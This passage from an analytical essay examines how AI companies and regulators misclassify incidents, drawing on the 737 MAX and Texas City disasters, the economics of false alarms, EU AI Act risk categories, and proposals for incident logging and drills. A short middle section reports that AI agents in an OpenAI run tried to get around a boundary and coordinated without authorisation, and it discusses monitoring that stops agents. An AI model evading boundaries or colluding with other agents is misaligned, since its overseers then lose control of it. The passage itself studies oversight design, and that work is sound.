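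A company in that position also has a weaker reason to stop than the public does. Suppose a pause would cost it $10 million, and a missed threat would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $100 million. Counting only its own losses, the company should pause if the probability of a threat is above about 9%. Counting everyone's losses, it should pause above about 1%. At any probability in between, the company saves money by continuing, while other people bear most of the risk. Liability for the damage or a regulator with the power to order a pause could close that gap, but more accurate labels would not.

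OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The new procedure will also specify which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. An on-call engineer will not need to work out what a model was trying to achieve, which would be very hard in the middle of the night.

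### The 737 MAX

Boeing underestimated the severity of a failure in the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic" on aviation's severity scale.

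Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. To check, it moved the tail surface in a simulator as MCAS would, and pilots assessed the result. But it did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a bad sensor reading, which would also set off several other warnings in the cockpit. In 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to work at lower speeds. Pilots evaluated it again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

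In October 2018 a faulty reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes while the crew dealt with warnings about speed, altitude and a possible stall. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same type of failure contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

The NTSB explains that the hazard rating determines the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training. The "major" rating allowed a failure rate 10,000 times as high as a "catastrophic" one would have. US rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. Since one bad sensor could activate MCAS, a catastrophic rating would probably have forced Boeing to redesign it.

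The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes other failures, including production pressure, undue influence on staff, and the omission of MCAS from information for pilots. It also describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took about 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against its rating, and a more detailed scale would not have made anyone act on that evidence.

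There were later chances to correct the mistake. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same problem, switched off the automatic system and landed safely. The captain told an engineer about several cockpit warnings, but the aircraft flew again and crashed. After that crash, according to The Columbian, the Federal Aviation Administration assessed the risk and allowed the 737 MAX to keep flying. The regulator could also have learned of the near miss on the previous flight before the second crash. An expert panel for the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the risk assessment process.

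### Injury rates at Texas City

At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, workers were filling a tower with flammable liquid. The control system showed a level of about 8 feet when the real level was 158 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP had judged its safety by its worker injury rate. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes the board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, saying that this rate covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment, is separate. A refinery can improve its injury rate with handrails and better boots while its gauges and valves decay. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that improving injury rates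 gave BP's executives a false sense of security.

The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), relied on a similar measure. According to CBS News, the Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and so paid less attention to rarer but catastrophic accidents. The refinery had several fatal accidents over 30 years. In that time OSHA made one planned process-safety inspection there, in 1998, and some narrower visits after accidents and complaints.

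Of the three cases, this one best supports the claim that misclassification misdirects oversight, because the board identified the regulator's way of choosing sites as a reason for the lack of attention. An AI regulator that chose companies to inspect by the number of complaints could repeat the mistake. It would spend most of its time on popular chatbots and might never visit a laboratory that had few customers but was testing a powerful model internally.

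Even at Texas City, the measure was only part of the explanation. EHS Today reports that budget cuts had left fewer operators and less money for training, and that executives had issued a "challenge" to cut a further 25% in 2005. A 2002 study had warned of a major accident, and a list of key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". Managers therefore cut spending despite having an accurate description of the danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made 26 recommendations after the accident, and the organisations concerned have carried out all but one to its satisfaction.

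Investigators examined these cases because disasters had happened, and warning signs look clearer in hindsight. Boeing must have rated many other failures as "major" without a crash showing the rating was wrong, and on-call staff at AI companies have probably let many tests continue without harm. Nobody can calculate how often people mistake threats for faults by looking only at the cases that ended badly.

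### The cost of false alarms

False alarms are less well documented than missed threats. A company that halts a harmless test loses a week, and no safety board writes a report about it. But false alarms can be dangerous as well as expensive, because they take up the time of the people who look for real threats.

Suppose the team with 5,085 flagged cases has time to investigate only 1,000 and chooses them at random. It will find about 18 of the 90 threats. If an equally sensitive test reduced the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, the number of flagged cases would fall to 1,089, and 1,000 investigations would find about 83 threats, more than four times as many. The earlier conclusion that every flagged case is worth escalating holds only if the team has enough people to investigate them all.

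Software security teams face a similar choice each time someone reports a flaw in a program they use. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of such flaws. An organisation that knows nothing else about a flaw should treat it as an emergency only if a break-in would cost more than about 100 times as much as an emergency repair. If a hospital would lose $5,000 by taking a system offline for an urgent update, the break-in would have to cost more than about $500,000.

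Even 1% would be too high for that hospital, because attackers who exploit a flaw somewhere may never use it there. But the other 99% would not all be harmless, since attackers may ignore some flaws only because everyone has already repaired them. Security teams get a better estimate than the average by asking whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected program, and what an intruder could do next. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so people can check old severity ratings against actual attacks. AI developers would need a similar record to find out which of their warnings were justified.

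OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's monitoring can stop an agent's work when it detects a possible problem, but can also miss problems or flag legitimate activity. A false alarm that stops a harmless job halfway burdens the customer too, so a company that counts only its own staff's time will underestimate F.

### Strict rules for systems that may be harmless

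The EU's high-risk category could produce a related kind of false alarm. The category covers safety and fundamental rights more than mass disasters, but a company that puts a harmless system through all of the category's requirements is still misdirecting effort.

appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) was an early attempt to estimate the scale of the problem. The German organisation, which helps companies adopt AI and wanted clearer rules, tried to classify 106 AI systems using the drafts of the Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not decide on the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

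These figures are now out of date. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 analysis did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3). Most of the systems came from industry, and some were harder to classify because information about them was lacking. The institute's later study, *Risky Business Safe Bets*, looked at 628 German AI start-ups and could not classify 69 (11%). Of the rest, about 25% were high-risk, 26% had only transparency duties and 48% were low-risk. The unclear share was much smaller than in 2023, but the two samples differ too much to show whether the final law was clearer than the drafts.

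Uncertainty alone can lead to too much compliance. Suppose wrongly treating a system as high-risk would cost a company €200,000, while wrongly treating it as low-risk would cost €2 million in fines and lost business. The company should follow the high-risk rules whenever it thinks there is more than a 9% chance that they apply. Most companies with an unclear case would then comply, many of them unnecessarily.

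Neither appliedAI study shows how often misclassification sends oversight to the wrong place. Both recorded which class each system seemed to belong to, but did not check whether the high-risk systems were harmful or the low-risk ones safe. A high-risk share of 58% would be reasonable if most of those systems could badly damage someone's health or career. Until the requirements start to apply in December 2027, nobody can compare what providers spend on compliance with the harm it prevents.

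### Does talk of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Critics of the catastrophic view often argue that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and false information. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and some also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

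As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

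In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. A few headlines probably do not distract the public from immediate harms, or do so too little for experiments of this size to detect reliably.

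However, the experiments measured concern, which people can have for several things at once. A participant could rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a regulator cannot send the same 20 inspectors to examine hiring tools and frontier models at the same time. The participants were also members of the public, who answered soon after reading and without having to give anything up. An official who worries equally about both risks might still move staff to whichever one a minister had recently asked about.

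The experiment could be adapted to budgets by giving officials a fixed number of inspection days to divide between, say, biased hiring tools, unsafe medical software and frontier models. Half the officials would first read about a catastrophic threat. If they gave fewer days to hiring tools and medical software than the other half did, and officials in real agencies made the same shift after such stories appeared in the news, the critics would have much better evidence.

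### Staff and money

Legislators' attention is easier to measure than regulators' time. Bird & Bird's *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems* counts 30 articles and 61 recitals (explanatory paragraphs) about high-risk systems in the AI Act, compared with 6 articles and 22 recitals about general-purpose AI. Combined, that is more than three times as many provisions on high-risk systems. These counts are at most weak evidence against the claim that catastrophic risks dominate AI policy in Europe, because the number of provisions is a very crude measure. One article that requires a company to test a frontier model could take more work to enforce than ten articles about paperwork.

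In some countries there may be hardly any oversight to misdirect. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that many EU member states were late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the AI Act, and that it was unclear how national and European officials would work together. In such a country, correctly classifying a dangerous hiring tool would achieve little, because there might be no authority to handle the case. In California, the Office of Emergency Services cannot demand a technical investigation, so extra staff could read incident reports faster without learning much more from them.

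None of these studies shows how the EU's AI Office, national authorities or California's Office of Emergency Services divide their staff and money between everyday faults and catastrophic threats, or whether a different division would prevent more harm. On this evidence, the claim that misclassification sends oversight to the wrong place depends on individual cases, mainly Texas City. The claim that fear of catastrophe takes resources from present harms has even less direct support.

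An agency has the right balance of oversight if moving one person from one area to another would not reduce total harm. Suppose one fewer inspector of products such as hiring tools would allow an extra $1 million of harm a year, and one more inspector of frontier models would prevent $3 million. The agency should then move inspectors to frontier models until the two figures are about equal. Total budgets and breakdowns by subject are not enough to show whether the balance is right, because an agency with 60 people working on products and five on frontier models might still have it right.

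The first figure is fairly easy to estimate from past inspections, but the second may be impossible to observe. If the frontier inspector's job is to prevent a $100 billion disaster, preventing $3 million of expected harm a year means lowering the disaster's annual probability by 0.003 percentage points. No agency could detect a change that small in its own records. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could therefore disagree about whether a budget was misallocated, even if they agree on every line of it.

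### Data that would measure the errors

Misclassified incidents are easier to measure than misallocated budgets. For each incident, a company or regulator could record the first label, the evidence available at the time, who made the decision, the hours spent on it, and the final label. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. But if companies investigate only incidents that already look serious, they will miss threats mislabeled as faults.

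To find those, reviewers would have to reopen cases that engineers had closed, without knowing the original label. A purely random sample would be inefficient. In the earlier example, the test cleared 94,915 cases, including 10 threats, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 10% chance of containing any. Reviewers should instead take most of their sample from cases in which an agent crossed a boundary it had been given, even if it did no damage, a group that would have included OpenAI's May sighting.

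Drills would give faster results. A company could place simulated incidents in the on-call team's queue without warning, some based on ordinary faults and some on threats. If the team escalated 45 of 50 simulated threats, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. The simulated faults would show how often the team raised false alarms. An outsider should write the scenarios, since a team that trains on its own past incidents may learn to recognise only those.

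Authorities could ask providers covered by the EU's high-risk rules what they spent on compliance and which defects that work uncovered. If 100 providers each spent €200,000 and found serious defects in two systems in total, the cost would be €10 million per defective system. That figure would leave out defects that developers avoided because they knew someone would check, so authorities would also need to compare these systems with similar ones that fell just outside the rules.
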